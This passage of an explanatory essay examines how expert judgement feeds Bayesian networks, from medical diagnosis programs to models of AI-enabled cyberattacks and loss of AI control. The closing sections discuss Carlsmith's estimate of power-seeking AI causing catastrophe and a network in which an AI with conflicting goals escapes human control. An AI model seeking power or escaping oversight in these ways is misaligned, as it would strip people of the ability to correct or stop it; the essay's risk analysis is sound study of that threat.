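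The team received 62 cases. It dropped 21 because the diagnosis was missing from one of the two knowledge bases, and three more because the patient had several diseases. It used 15 while developing the program, which left 23 for the test. Dropping the 21 cases made the comparison fair but made the test easier than real practice, since a doctor can't know in advance whether a patient's disease is on the program's list. The team also entered only findings that the course had marked as relevant, on average 18 present and 20 absent per case.

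| Position of the correct diagnosis | QMR | Probabilistic version | Probabilistic version with the same leak for every finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| In the top five | 21 | 18 | 14 |
| In the top ten | 21 | 20 | 16 |
| In the top 20 | 22 | 20 | 16 |

Middleton and colleagues concluded that the two programs performed comparably, and a statistical test found no significant difference between them. With only 23 cases, though, the test could easily have missed a real difference. QMR was also at a disadvantage because its designers meant doctors to use it interactively, but the team ran it only once per case.

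The last column shows the results when the team replaced every leak probability with 1 in 100,000. With leaks that small, almost every finding, however ordinary, needs a disease to explain it. In a patient with giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries, the correct diagnosis fell from 1st place to 352nd. The team's own leaks were rough, but much better than a single value for everything. Giving every disease the same prior, however, made little difference. The team thought its own priors might be inaccurate, or that the findings might have outweighed them.

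The test also turned up a false zero, this one from hospital statistics. The statistics listed 3,000 patients with primary aldosteronism, a hormone disorder, and 3,000 of them were women. The program subtracted the number of women from the total and gave men a prior of zero, so it ruled out the disease in a man who had it. The smallest figure in the statistics was 2,000, so a smaller group of men could have gone unlisted. The team assumed there were 1,000 and ran the case again.

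### Pathfinder and its own expert

*An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) compared the old version of the lymph node program, which assumed that features were independent, with the new one. Other pathologists had referred the 53 test cases to Nathwani, so the cases were probably hard. A pathologist who had recently trained with him examined the slides and entered the features she saw into both versions.

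Heckerman and Nathwani didn't use the patient's actual disease as the correct answer, because specialists tend to recognise a disease at a glance and then report the features that fit it, which makes any program look good. Non-specialists miss some features and misread others. In a separate study that judged the programs against the true disease, a non-specialist's mistakes at the microscope completely hid the difference between the two versions. This suggests that for an ordinary pathologist, errors in the observations matter more than the improvements that took Heckerman and Nathwani about 40 extra hours.

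Nathwani therefore read the list of features that the other pathologist had entered and gave his own probabilities for the diseases, which became the standard. He also rated the two versions' answers from 0 to 10 without knowing which was which. The old version averaged 8.0 and the new one 8.9. The old version's best diagnosis matched the best one according to his probabilities in 47 cases, and the new version's matched in 50.

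A difference of three cases can matter because some mistakes are much worse than others. If a pathologist mistakes a viral infection for cat-scratch disease, the patient takes a few weeks of unnecessary antibiotics, but mistaking Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, for mononucleosis is often fatal. Heckerman and Nathwani measured the harm in micromorts, each a one in a million chance of death. Compared with following Nathwani's diagnoses, following the old version's added 340 micromorts to the average patient's risk, and following the new version's added 16. Nathwani valued avoiding one micromort at $20, which makes the new version worth about $6,000 more per case. Most cases had no loss, so a few bad mistakes account for the whole gap. Heckerman and Nathwani estimated that chance would produce a larger gap 8% of the time.

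They concluded that Pathfinder was at least as accurate as its expert, Nathwani. The evidence doesn't support that, because his opinion was the standard and he had also supplied the network's probabilities. The network agreed with him in 50 of 53 cases, which shows that it can reproduce his judgement from a list of features, an achievement with more than 60 diseases to choose from. The test can't show how often he was right. Course slides by the computer scientist Daphne Koller later described the result as agreement with an "expert panel", which makes the test sound more independent than it was.

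The study is more convincing about what improved the program. Nathwani rated the new version much higher in 12 cases. In five of them, the main reason was that he had given better probabilities when he could consider one feature given another. For example, he judged the colour of a large cell's contents more accurately once he had specified the kind of cell. The improvement came directly from modelling dependencies between features in only three cases.

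In two cases, Nathwani had said that certain clusters of cells never appear in most of the diseases, but then saw them in unexpected places while testing an earlier version. He watched for them in his daily work over the next year and gave better probabilities the second time. As in Leeds, the expert improved after seeing where he had been wrong.

### Outside patients and clinical use

By 1991, pathologists were using a commercial version of Pathfinder called Intellipath. Few networks seem to have followed it. Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Scoping Review of Bayesian Networks in Healthcare*, searched for papers published from 2012 to 2018 and found 123 that described a network meant to help with medical decisions. The published version of the review, Kyrimi (2021), counts how far each one got:

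| What the paper included | Papers out of 123 |
|---|---|
| A test of accuracy by an accepted method | 94 |
| Acceptable accuracy on data other than the original set | 6 |
| An interface for doctors or patients | 12 |
| A small study of whether it could affect decisions | 3 |
| A trial in practice | 0 |
| Any sign of current clinical use | 0 |

Even six may be too high a count of the networks that worked on outside patients, because the review also counted tests on later patients from the same place. Tests on outside data are also rare for other medical software. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) report that fewer than 4% of machine learning studies in leading medical informatics journals include one.

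Testing a network on outside data matters because performance often drops. *A Bayesian Network to Predict the Risk of Post Influenza Vaccination Guillain-Barré* describes a network trained on reports of side effects to recognise a rare nerve disorder after flu vaccination. It identified 79% of the cases in internal data but only 66% in outside data. It was slightly better at recognising people without the disorder in the outside data, at 92% compared with 89%.

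A network can also have a high area under the curve and still make many wrong predictions. *Analysis of survival-related factors in patients with endometrial cancer* tested a network on 104 patients from the researchers' hospital. Its area under the curve was 0.85, which means that if we picked one patient who survived for five years and one who didn't, the network would give the survivor the higher chance of survival about 85% of the time. But it wrongly predicted death for 33 of the 80 survivors. It was right for 68% of patients, whereas predicting survival for everyone would have been right for 77%. The network identified all 24 patients who died, though, and predicting survival for everyone would have missed them.

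The newer review by Polotskaya, Muñoz-Valencia and colleagues (2024), *Bayesian Networks for the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Diseases*, found an average area under the curve above 0.75 in the 60 papers it covered and concluded that networks can be reliable aids to doctors. But the area under the curve depends only on how a network ranks patients. Halving every patient's probability of disease would leave it unchanged, yet a doctor who used those probabilities to decide on treatment would make different choices.

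Neither review shows whether networks built by experts do better than those learned from data. Most builders now use data. In Kyrimi's count, 96 of the 123 networks took their probabilities purely from data, six purely from experts or the literature, and 13 from both. The review left out papers that compared the accuracy of several algorithms, so it doesn't compare the two approaches directly. It did assess whether each network had a clear logic and seemed to describe what it was meant to. Of the 42 that passed, two thirds came mainly from expert knowledge and only eight entirely from data. That makes expert-built networks easier to believe, but it isn't evidence that they are more accurate. In the Leeds comparison, one of the few to run the same program with both kinds of probabilities, the program did better with the survey data.

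The work is also hard for outsiders to repeat. Only three of the 19 papers that used expert knowledge to set probabilities described the process in depth, and only seven of the 123 papers published all their probabilities.

Builders turn to experts when data is scarce, and the same scarcity makes the finished network hard to test. *Assessing Serious Spinal Pathology Using Bayesian Network Decision Support* describes a network that clinicians built because there was little structured data on dangerous causes of back pain. The network was accurate in some areas and needed more work in others. In *Dynamic Bayesian networks for prediction of health status and treatment effect*, an expert had to guess how a leukaemia patient's general health depends on endurance, complications and the stage of the disease, because nobody had detailed enough clinical data. For the same reason, the researchers could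 check only some of the network's variables.

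## How do models of AI misuse use expert judgement?

People who model the misuse of AI usually have even less data than the builders of medical networks, because criminals don't publish records of their failed attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025 by SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, is one of the first detailed attempts. It presents nine models of cyberattacks, each a Bayesian network for one kind of attacker and victim. The attackers range from amateurs who commit invoice fraud to government agencies that spy on defence companies.

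Each network estimates a year's damage by multiplying four risk factors:

Total risk = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The chance of success is itself a product, because an attack has several steps and the model assumes that all of them must succeed.

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios. It concerns ransomware, in which criminals steal or lock a company's data and demand payment. The attackers are groups of about ten people, and the victims are companies with 75 to 250 employees. The team began with a baseline, meaning the risk when attackers get no useful help from AI:

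| Risk factor | Baseline |
|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 10 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% |
| Damage per success | about $0.8 million |
| Total | about $102 million a year |

### How firm is the baseline?

The team took these figures from industry surveys, government reports and past cases, and one cybersecurity expert reviewed each model. The sources often disagreed. One security firm put the average ransom payment at $2.73 million, and another put it at about $550,000. For companies of the relevant size, the team had an average of $106,000, which it treated as a median. It multiplied this by about five, the ratio of the mean to the median in an older survey, to estimate a mean of $550,000. It then assumed that 30% of victims pay, because two sources agreed on that, although a third suggested that more than half do. The result is an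 average of $165,000 per successful attack. If 56% of victims paid, the average would be $308,000.

The team checked the baseline against reported ransom payments. The baseline implies that a group earns about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs. The team thinks roughly 3,000 people work in this trade, which would bring the total to about $600 million a year. The reported worldwide total for 2024 was $813 million.

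That is a reasonable match, but it tests only the product of the factors, so half as many attempts with twice the chance of success would give the same income. The check also doesn't test the cost of recovering from an attack, which makes up four fifths of the damage in the model and comes from a single company's surveys.

### From test scores to risk factors

The team then asked how each factor would change if attackers had unrestricted use of an AI system with a given level of ability. It measured ability with two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that people had reported for a reward. The experts estimated each factor's value, assuming the AI could solve every task up to a certain difficulty.

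This only works if the tasks can be ranked by difficulty. For Cybench, the researchers ranked the tasks by how long the fastest human team took on each. BountyBench has no such measure, so they had language models rank the tasks in four different ways and merged the four lists.

AI systems don't solve tasks in order of difficulty, which makes their scores awkward to enter into the model. The best system on BountyBench at the time had solved five tasks, at positions 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in a list of 47 ordered from easiest to hardest. The team added these positions to get 113, then found how many tasks, counting from the easiest, they could include before the sum of positions passed 113. The answer was 14, because 1 + 2 + … + 14 is 105 and adding 15 would give 120. The model therefore treats the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder, although it had solved only two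 of those 14, along with three much harder tasks.

Some of the links between benchmarks and factors are also weak. The team tied the size of the ransom to Cybench, but acknowledged that it probably has little to do with either benchmark. Several experts said they couldn't see how to estimate the chance that a victim pays from the test tasks, since a system that is very good at coding may be no better at negotiating. The oncologists in Amsterdam had treated patients like the ones in their questions, but nobody had seen an attacker with an AI that could solve exactly the number of tasks in the question.

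### Nine experts and fifty estimates

The team got the estimates from a Delphi study, in which experts estimate separately, see and discuss one another's reasons, and then estimate again. Murray and colleagues, who describe the method in full, note that the nuclear industry also commonly relies on expert estimates.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached agreed to take part. They worked only on the ransomware scenario, which had ten inputs to estimate at five levels of AI ability, so each expert made 50 estimates per round. Each estimate consisted of a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and a level of confidence that the truth lay between the lowest and highest values, which makes 200 numbers per round. The experts also wrote down their reasons. Between the two rounds they met online for a discussion led by superforecasters (people with a strong record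 in forecasting contests).

The AI risk modellers asked experts how confident they were in their ranges, so they didn't have to guess what a range meant, as the London heart team did when its cardiologists said "30 to 40%". But the process took weeks or months, and the modellers had to limit the number of questions. They didn't ask about any step with a baseline chance of at least 85%. Skipping one such step makes little difference, because AI could raise an 85% chance by a factor of at most 1.18.

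Nine volunteers out of 43 may not be typical of the field. The experts who declined may have been busier, or more doubtful that anyone could answer such questions, and the estimates don't include their views.

### Multiplying ranges

The experts gave ranges, so the team couldn't just multiply their answers together. It first turned each range into a curve. For probabilities it used the beta distribution, as InterBeta does. For quantities such as the number of attackers, it used a related curve called the PERT distribution, which has a lowest value, a most likely value and a highest value. Its average is

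(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the cost of recovery is most likely $0.65 million but could be anywhere from $0.3 million to $1.5 million, the average is $0.73 million. The average is higher than the most likely value because the range extends further above that value than below it. An expert's "highest plausible value" isn't an absolute limit, so the team's program moved the ends of the curve until the expert's range contained about the right share of the probability.

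The team then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws one value at random from each curve, multiplies the values to get a total and records it. After thousands of repetitions, the totals show how likely each level of damage is, given the experts' uncertainty.

Multiplying the experts' best guesses would be quicker than running a simulation, but it can give a very different answer. In one simulation of the ransomware scenario, with 100,000 draws, nine steps before the ransom demand could fail. The product of their most likely values is about 11%, but the most common chance of success in the simulation was 1.6%, and the middle 90% of draws ranged from 0.4% to 15%. The simulated result is lower because each step's curve has a long tail of low values, and with nine steps there is a good chance that at least a few values come from the tails.

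In each draw, the team took all the values from the same expert. This changes the average if experts who expect more attackers also expect more attempts per attacker. For example, if one expert estimates 10 attackers with 100 attempts each and another estimates 40 attackers with 400 attempts each, their totals are 1,000 and 16,000 attempts, which average 8,500. Choosing an expert at random for each value separately would give an average of 25 × 250, or 6,250.

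### Asking about each step given only the one before

The exact rule for the chance that a series of steps all succeed is

P(attack) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 given step 1) × P(step 3 given steps 1 and 2) × …

An expert estimating the chance that the ninth step succeeds has to keep eight earlier successes in mind. SaferAI's team simplified this by asking for the chance of each step given only that the previous one succeeded. The team argued that this is equivalent, because the whole attack fails if any step fails.

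That argument isn't quite enough, because a step can be essential to the attack without being essential to the next step. The shortcut is exact if nobody can complete a step without having completed all the earlier ones. It is also exact if, once you know that one step succeeded, the steps before it give no further information about the next. The first condition can't be taken for granted here, since the team notes that attackers may not follow the listed order and may repeat a step several times.

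The second fails when something hidden affects every step. Suppose half of the companies have weak defences, and an attacker gets past each step 90% of the time. The other half have strong defences, and the attacker gets past each step 10% of the time.

| Method | Three steps | Nine steps |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rule | 36.5% | 19.4% |
| Each step given only the one before | 33.6% | 10.2% |
| Each step on its own | 12.5% | 0.2% |

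The shortcut is far better than ignoring the connections between steps, but after nine steps its answer is about half the correct one. This is because each success is further evidence that the company has weak defences, and the shortcut takes only the latest success into account. Its answer can also be too high. If every step adds to the risk that someone notices the intruder, a long run of successes makes the next one less likely than the shortcut implies.

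The team points out that the benchmark score captures one hidden cause, the AI's ability, but not the quality of the victim's defences, which some of the experts thought mattered more than AI for certain steps.

How much harm this did depends on how the experts understood the question. An expert who hears that the previous step succeeded may well picture an attack that has gone smoothly from the start, in which case the answer fits the exact rule. Another may assume only that the previous step succeeded. The vets in the swine fever study may have differed in a similar way. Asking for the chance of each step "given that all the earlier steps succeeded" would remove the ambiguity without adding any questions.

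The team acknowledges that the shortcut also prevents the network from calculating, for example, how likely one step was to succeed given that another did. The network can calculate a total, but it can't update its probabilities from evidence about an attack, as a diagnostic network does from symptoms.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, so an estimate of 70% can't double, while an estimate of ten attackers can rise to 20 or 500.

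The discussion between rounds shows that the experts also disagreed about questions of how crime works, which experience in computer security doesn't settle. Some thought AI would bring in new groups by supplying the technical skill they lacked. Others thought skill wasn't the main obstacle, since a ransomware gang needs a reputation and contacts before victims take it seriously. AI could also save a group a lot of time on each attack, but the group might not launch many more attacks if that made the police more likely to notice it.

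The medical networks hardly had this problem, because their inputs were all probabilities. The cardiologists never had to say how many babies would arrive.

The team also tested whether the experts knew when to be unsure. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has some reason to give a wider range. For each expert, the team measured how closely the width of the ranges followed the distance of the best guesses from the group's average, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so for some experts the two were barely related. The team says this isn't a test of calibration, because the whole group could be wrong.

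Some answers look like slips. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same value at all five levels of AI ability.

High estimates from a few experts have a large effect on the average. If eight experts' answers imply damage of $100 million a year and a ninth's imply $2 billion, the average is $311 million, about three times the figure implied by the other eight. The team's results were similarly skewed, with the average of the human experts' totals above the middle half of the simulated results.

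### Language models in the role of experts

The other eight scenarios needed thousands more estimates, and the team didn't have the experts to make them. Instead, it had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented cybersecurity specialists. The prompts gave the model the baseline and a series of reasoning steps to follow before it estimated the uplift. A second round of estimates made little difference, so the team ran only one round. A human expert then read all the answers to look for implausible ones.

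The team compared the language model's estimates with the human experts' on the ransomware scenario. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. Three of the four risk factors are quantities, so multiplying them widens the gap. If all three are half as large, the total is an eighth as large. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the language model's.

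The close match on probabilities is less surprising because the humans and the language model started from the same baseline, and probabilities leave little room to differ. The match is also evidence only that the language model agreed with nine people. Like Pathfinder's agreement with Nathwani, it can't show that either was right.

The language model also differed from the experts in ways that matter for the other eight scenarios. Its five invented specialists disagreed less than the nine real ones. Unlike the human experts, it didn't become less certain when considering more capable AI. It sometimes gave a lower uplift for a harder task than for an easier one, although the prompt specified that an AI able to do the harder task could also do the easier one.

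The language model's narrow ranges probably distorted some of the results. With the AI of late 2025, the models showed higher risk than the baseline in seven scenarios and lower risk in two (ransomware against large companies and espionage by a leading state). The language model's stated reason for the lower risk was that AI tools might get in a skilled attacker's way. But the team found another cause in how it handled the baseline ranges. Many were lopsided, with a long tail on one side, and the language model often replaced them with narrower, more even ones.

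This can lower the average even if nobody thinks AI makes attackers worse. Suppose the baseline damage is most likely $1 million but could be from $0.5 million to $10 million. The PERT average is $2.4 million. If the language model keeps the most likely value at $1 million and gives a range from $0.8 million to $1.3 million, the average falls to about $1 million. The risk model would then estimate that AI had cut the damage by more than half.

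The team also worked out how much each factor contributed to the change in each scenario. For example, if the number of attackers doubles and the chance of success quadruples, the total doubles three times, and the chance of success accounts for two of those doublings. No factor contributed the most in all nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker did not contribute the most in any of them. Eight of the nine breakdowns rest on the language model's estimates, which tend to be low for the factors that are quantities rather than probabilities.

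### What the team says about its own numbers

The team calls the results illustrative and does "not recommend making use of the exact numbers for decision-making". It thinks they can still help with comparisons, such as deciding which defences to improve first. That seems right for comparisons within the ransomware scenario. Comparisons between scenarios are more doubtful, because the shape of a language model's range alone turned an increase in risk into a decrease.

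Murray and colleagues argue that an advantage of numerical estimates is that events can show them to be wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the damage stays flat, something in the model is wrong. SaferAI's models give two forecasts that could be tested this way. The "state of the art" forecast describes attackers using the best AI of October 2025, when the highest scores the team had were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. AI has improved a great deal since then, so this forecast already describes the past. The "saturated" forecast describes attackers whose AI can solve essentially all the tasks in both benchmarks.

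Even after AI systems reach that level, the comparison will be hard to make. These are the language model's estimates of yearly damage in the ransomware scenario:

| AI available to attackers | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Solves both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

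The two ranges overlap almost completely, so a year with $200 million of damage would fit either one. A year with $20 million would be surprising under the saturated forecast, but the cause might only be that companies had improved their defences or that many criminals couldn't get unrestricted use of the AI. The model assumes that defences stay the same and that attackers can always get past an AI company's safeguards. To test the experts' estimates, someone would have to measure each factor separately, such as how many groups are active and how often each one attacks.

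### Putting defences into the network

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, propose using a Bayesian network that includes defences to estimate the probability that a risk threshold has been crossed. These thresholds are the points at which an AI company promises to add safeguards or hold back a system. They found that most published thresholds use words such as "meaningful" and "significant" without defining them, and treat danger as either present or absent.

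The example network models phishing, where criminals send fraudulent messages to trick people into giving away passwords or money. Some variables describe the attack, such as how well the AI writes, and others describe the defence, such as the email filter and how quickly defenders adapt. The network's output is the chance that an employee opens a malicious email.

Jackson and colleagues quote a 2024 study in which an AI system researched people and wrote to them, and 54% clicked on the link, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing messages. In the same study, a language model recognised 97.25% of phishing messages and raised no false alarms. A Bayesian network that left out defences would show AI making phishing 4.5 times as effective. But if that language model filtered every AI-written message, only about 1.5% would lead to a click, far below the 12% for ordinary messages with no filter.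 The click rate in real offices is somewhere in between, since many don't have such a filter and criminals would rewrite their messages to get past it.

Adding defences to a model adds questions for the experts. If an outcome depends directly on five variables, each with three levels, its probability table has 243 rows. SaferAI's chain avoids such large tables because each step depends only on the previous step and a benchmark score.

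Jackson and colleagues suggest giving each expert's probability estimate an implicit sample, as the London team did, with a size that depends on the expert's confidence. The size will matter more for AI because real cases are scarcer. Suppose an expert's estimate of 10% counts as 91 cases, as the cardiologists' estimate for grunting did. If three of the first five real attacks succeed, the estimate rises only to about 13%.

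They also think that asking experts whether they agree with the finished model is not a sufficient test. They list other tests, such as checking whether the network leaves out an important variable and whether its results agree with those of teams that deliberately try to misuse the AI. The test most similar to the medical ones gives the network only data from before a known incident and checks whether it would have predicted the incident. They haven't run these tests yet. Their phishing network is an illustration and doesn't have a full set of elicited numbers, and they acknowledge that there is no standard way to turn an AI system's test results into probabilities.

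### Asking for the final probability

Researchers can also leave out the network and ask experts for the final probability directly. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. It then asked how that chance would change if language models reached certain abilities, or if governments and companies took certain precautions.

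The median expert estimated an annual risk of 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models had several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. By 2025, leading models were already doing much better than expert virologists on a test of this kind.

The forecast can't be checked the way its condition can. An annual risk of 0.3% means about one such epidemic in 333 years, and 1.5% means about one in 67 years. Ten years without one would have a probability of 97% under the lower figure and 86% under the higher one, so they would be only weak evidence against the higher figure.

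The median also makes the result look more settled than an average would. In the example of nine experts, where eight estimated $100 million of damage and one estimated $2 billion, the median is $100 million and the higher estimate has no effect. Under SaferAI's method, that estimate triples the result. Neither choice is obviously wrong, but a reader who compares a median from one study with an average from another could mistake the difference in method for a difference in risk.

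Asking experts only for the final number means the modeller doesn't have to combine the steps, but it hides the experts' reasoning. Two experts who both say 1.5% might disagree about the steps that lead to it. Heckerman's reason for asking an expert only for the parts applies here too, since these experts had to combine the steps in their heads.

The institute checked a related forecast. In mid-2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether access to language models improved people's laboratory skills. Experts and superforecasters predicted the results before seeing them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the institute reports that the superforecasters were more accurate than the specialists in biosecurity or virology. Most of the forecasters then slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large epidemic in 2028.

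The forecasters also said they would expect the chance of a human-caused outbreak to double if a later trial found that language models made people five times as successful. In a model like SaferAI's, a fivefold rise in the chance of success would multiply the total by five. The forecasters presumably thought that laboratory skill is only one of the obstacles, and their answer gives a rough idea of how much it matters compared with the rest.

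The forecasters' estimates of the epidemic risk moved much closer together after they saw the trial results and one another's forecasts. The trial could have given them good evidence, but people also tend to move towards a group's view once they know it. Because the forecasters saw both, the narrower range doesn't show that their estimates had become more accurate.

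## How do models of losing control of AI use expert judgement?

Models of losing control of AI estimate the chance that AI systems will seek power in ways nobody intended and that people won't be able to stop them. This has never happened on a catastrophic scale, so nearly every number in these models is somebody's judgement. The experts in SaferAI's ransomware study, by contrast, started from a baseline, because ransomware gangs exist and some of their victims report what they paid.

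### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) estimates the chance that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential) by 2070. Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. He split the argument into six premises, gave each a probability assuming all the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the six probabilities.

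Open Philanthropy also asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities, and in 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same questions to superforecasters.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Chain so far | Range among reviewers | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% | 10% to over 99% | 80% |
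| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | 20% to 90% | 90% |
| AI that won't seek power is much harder to build than AI that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 0.1% to 80% | 58% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 10% to 95% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | under 1% to 95% | 5% |
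| That amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | under 0.1% to 98% | 40% |

Carlsmith was least sure about the third premise. He expected that removing every tendency to seek power would be very difficult. But an AI only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets, and he thought testing would reveal many problems before anyone used the system. On the fifth premise, he pointed out that $1 trillion in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the end of human control.

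He thought the premises were too imprecise for proper forecasting. He gave numbers because phrases such as "significant risk" hide what a person believes, and because numbers make it easier for others to say where they disagree. Multiplying his lowest plausible values gave a total of about 1%, and multiplying his highest gave about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which arguments he had in mind.

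In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. The note announcing this gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises he had changed his mind about. Letting readers see this was the main benefit of splitting the estimate into premises.

### What the reviewers disagreed about

Twelve reviewers gave total probabilities ranging from 0.00002% to over 77%. The median is about 3% and the average about 17%, so the choice between them matters even more here than in the ransomware study.

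The philosopher David Thorstad, who gave the lowest total, put the third premise at 0.1% and the fifth at 0.5%. Those two answers alone make his total about 32,000 times lower than Carlsmith's.

David Wallace, another philosopher, reached 2% for different reasons. He gave the first premise only 10%, but thought that AI systems that sought power would very probably do great damage and go on to disempower humanity. If the first premise turned out to be true, his total would rise to about 17% and Carlsmith's from 5% to 8%, while Thorstad's would hardly change. AI has advanced a great deal since these reviews, so some of the low totals, those that relied on a low probability for the first premise, are now out of date.

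Carlsmith noted that the sixth premise, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, is largely a matter of ethics. Skill at forecasting doesn't help much with that, yet replacing his 95% with the superforecasters' 40% more than halves the overall probability. One reviewer gave this premise less than 0.1%, perhaps after misreading it, while the others who answered gave it at least 50%.

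Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, assigned his own probabilities to Carlsmith's six premises before looking at Carlsmith's numbers. He got an overall estimate of 3%, which he then revised to about 4%. This is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on one person's judgement. But Shah used the same premises, and Carlsmith warned that the people he discussed these questions with were heavily selected for being worried about them.

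### Do long chains push the answer down?

The most common objection to Carlsmith's method is that splitting a question into many steps biases the answer downwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called this the "multiple-stage fallacy". Carlsmith took the objection seriously and described three ways the bias could arise.

People may be reluctant to give very high probabilities, so each extra premise can make the overall probability too low. Someone who believes that each of six steps is 98% likely should get 89% overall, but if caution makes them write 90% for each step, they get 53%.

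Experts may also fail to imagine what the earlier premises imply. To estimate the probability of the fifth premise properly, an expert has to picture a world in which AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage, despite the warnings that probably came first. An expert who is still picturing today's world will give too low a probability.

Finally, the catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. A commenter on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* noticed that Carlsmith treated the chain's 5% as roughly the whole risk from power-seeking AI. In the finished report, Carlsmith accepted that the chain gives a lower bound and suggested adding a percentage point or two.

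In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares called Carlsmith's 5% estimate "much too low". He reduced the chain to three premises, gave them probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, and arrived at about 77%. He argued that survival requires many things to go right, so the long chain of premises should describe survival instead of catastrophe. Most of the gap between the two estimates comes from different beliefs about AI, since Carlsmith's own three-premise version still gives about 5%.

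Carlsmith replied that a short argument or a direct guess can hide how many things have to go wrong. Some events do need many conditions, and a bias in one method doesn't prove that another is better. He also rewrote the argument in terms of how humanity might avoid catastrophe, and put the chance of success at 95%. This is weak evidence against the objection, because he deliberately kept the numbers consistent across versions. Giving the long version to one group of experts and the short version to another would be a better test.

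Two sets of answers to Carlsmith's questions do fit the objection. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the reviewers who raised it, gave six probabilities that multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' six medians multiply to 0.2%, while their overall estimate was 1%. Part of the superforecasters' gap may come from multiplying medians, since the result needn't equal the median of their individual products. Nobody knows whether the products or the overall estimates are closer to the truth.

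### Drawing the argument as a network

Several reviewers thought that much depended on "warning shots", meaning smaller failures that would alarm people in time. Warning shots could make people more careful about what they build, stop dangerous systems from doing great damage, and help people regain control afterwards. In Carlsmith's chain, the expert has to account for these effects separately in each probability. Neel Nanda, another reviewer, suggested making warning shots their own variable.

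The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, whose members included Sam Clarke and David Manheim, mapped the main disagreements about advanced AI and how they connect, so that one uncertainty could affect several later questions. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter from about 2025, reproduces a project diagram that includes Carlsmith's chain as the "inside view", an estimate based on the details of the argument. The diagram also includes an "outside view", based on general comparisons, and a weight for combining the two.

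The project's members concentrated on the map and left most of the probabilities for later, although their software could accept them. The map can therefore show that two people disagree about the same variable, but not how much the disagreement matters. Someone would also have to judge how much weight to give the inside view and the outside view, and that judgement would strongly affect the result if the inside view gave 5% and the outside view 0.1%.

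TD_Pilditch (2022), in *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, went further and built a complete Bayesian network with 11 variables. Pilditch's field is modelling complex inferences, not AI, and the original forum post was an entry in a prize competition. Pilditch argued for splitting up the question because a single probability hides the assumptions behind it and a simple chain ignores causes that affect several steps at once.

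The network's structure comes from criminal trials. To cause a catastrophe, an AI needs a motive (goals that conflict with people's), the opportunity (the ability to escape their control) and the means (access to systems powerful enough to do the damage). Someone must also have built such an AI, which depends partly on whether people want one.

None of the probabilities came from a survey. These are the main ones for 2070:

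| Input | Probability | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Building the AI is affordable | 65% | A forecast of computing power by Ajeya Cotra |
| A workable design exists | 65% | Carlsmith |
| People want the AI if they can't see the danger | 80% | Carlsmith |
| Catastrophe follows if every condition is met | 95% | Carlsmith |
| People can't see the danger | 50% | Pilditch |
| The AI's surroundings give it enough access to cause a catastrophe | 20% | Pilditch |
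| The AI has conflicting goals, given the design | 60% or 80% | Pilditch |
| It can escape control, given the design | 60% or 80% | Pilditch |
| People want the AI if they can see that it has conflicting goals and can escape | 1% | Pilditch |

The higher figures for goals and for escape apply when the people using the AI don't understand the system they are putting it into. Pilditch thought there was a 40% chance that they wouldn't understand it.

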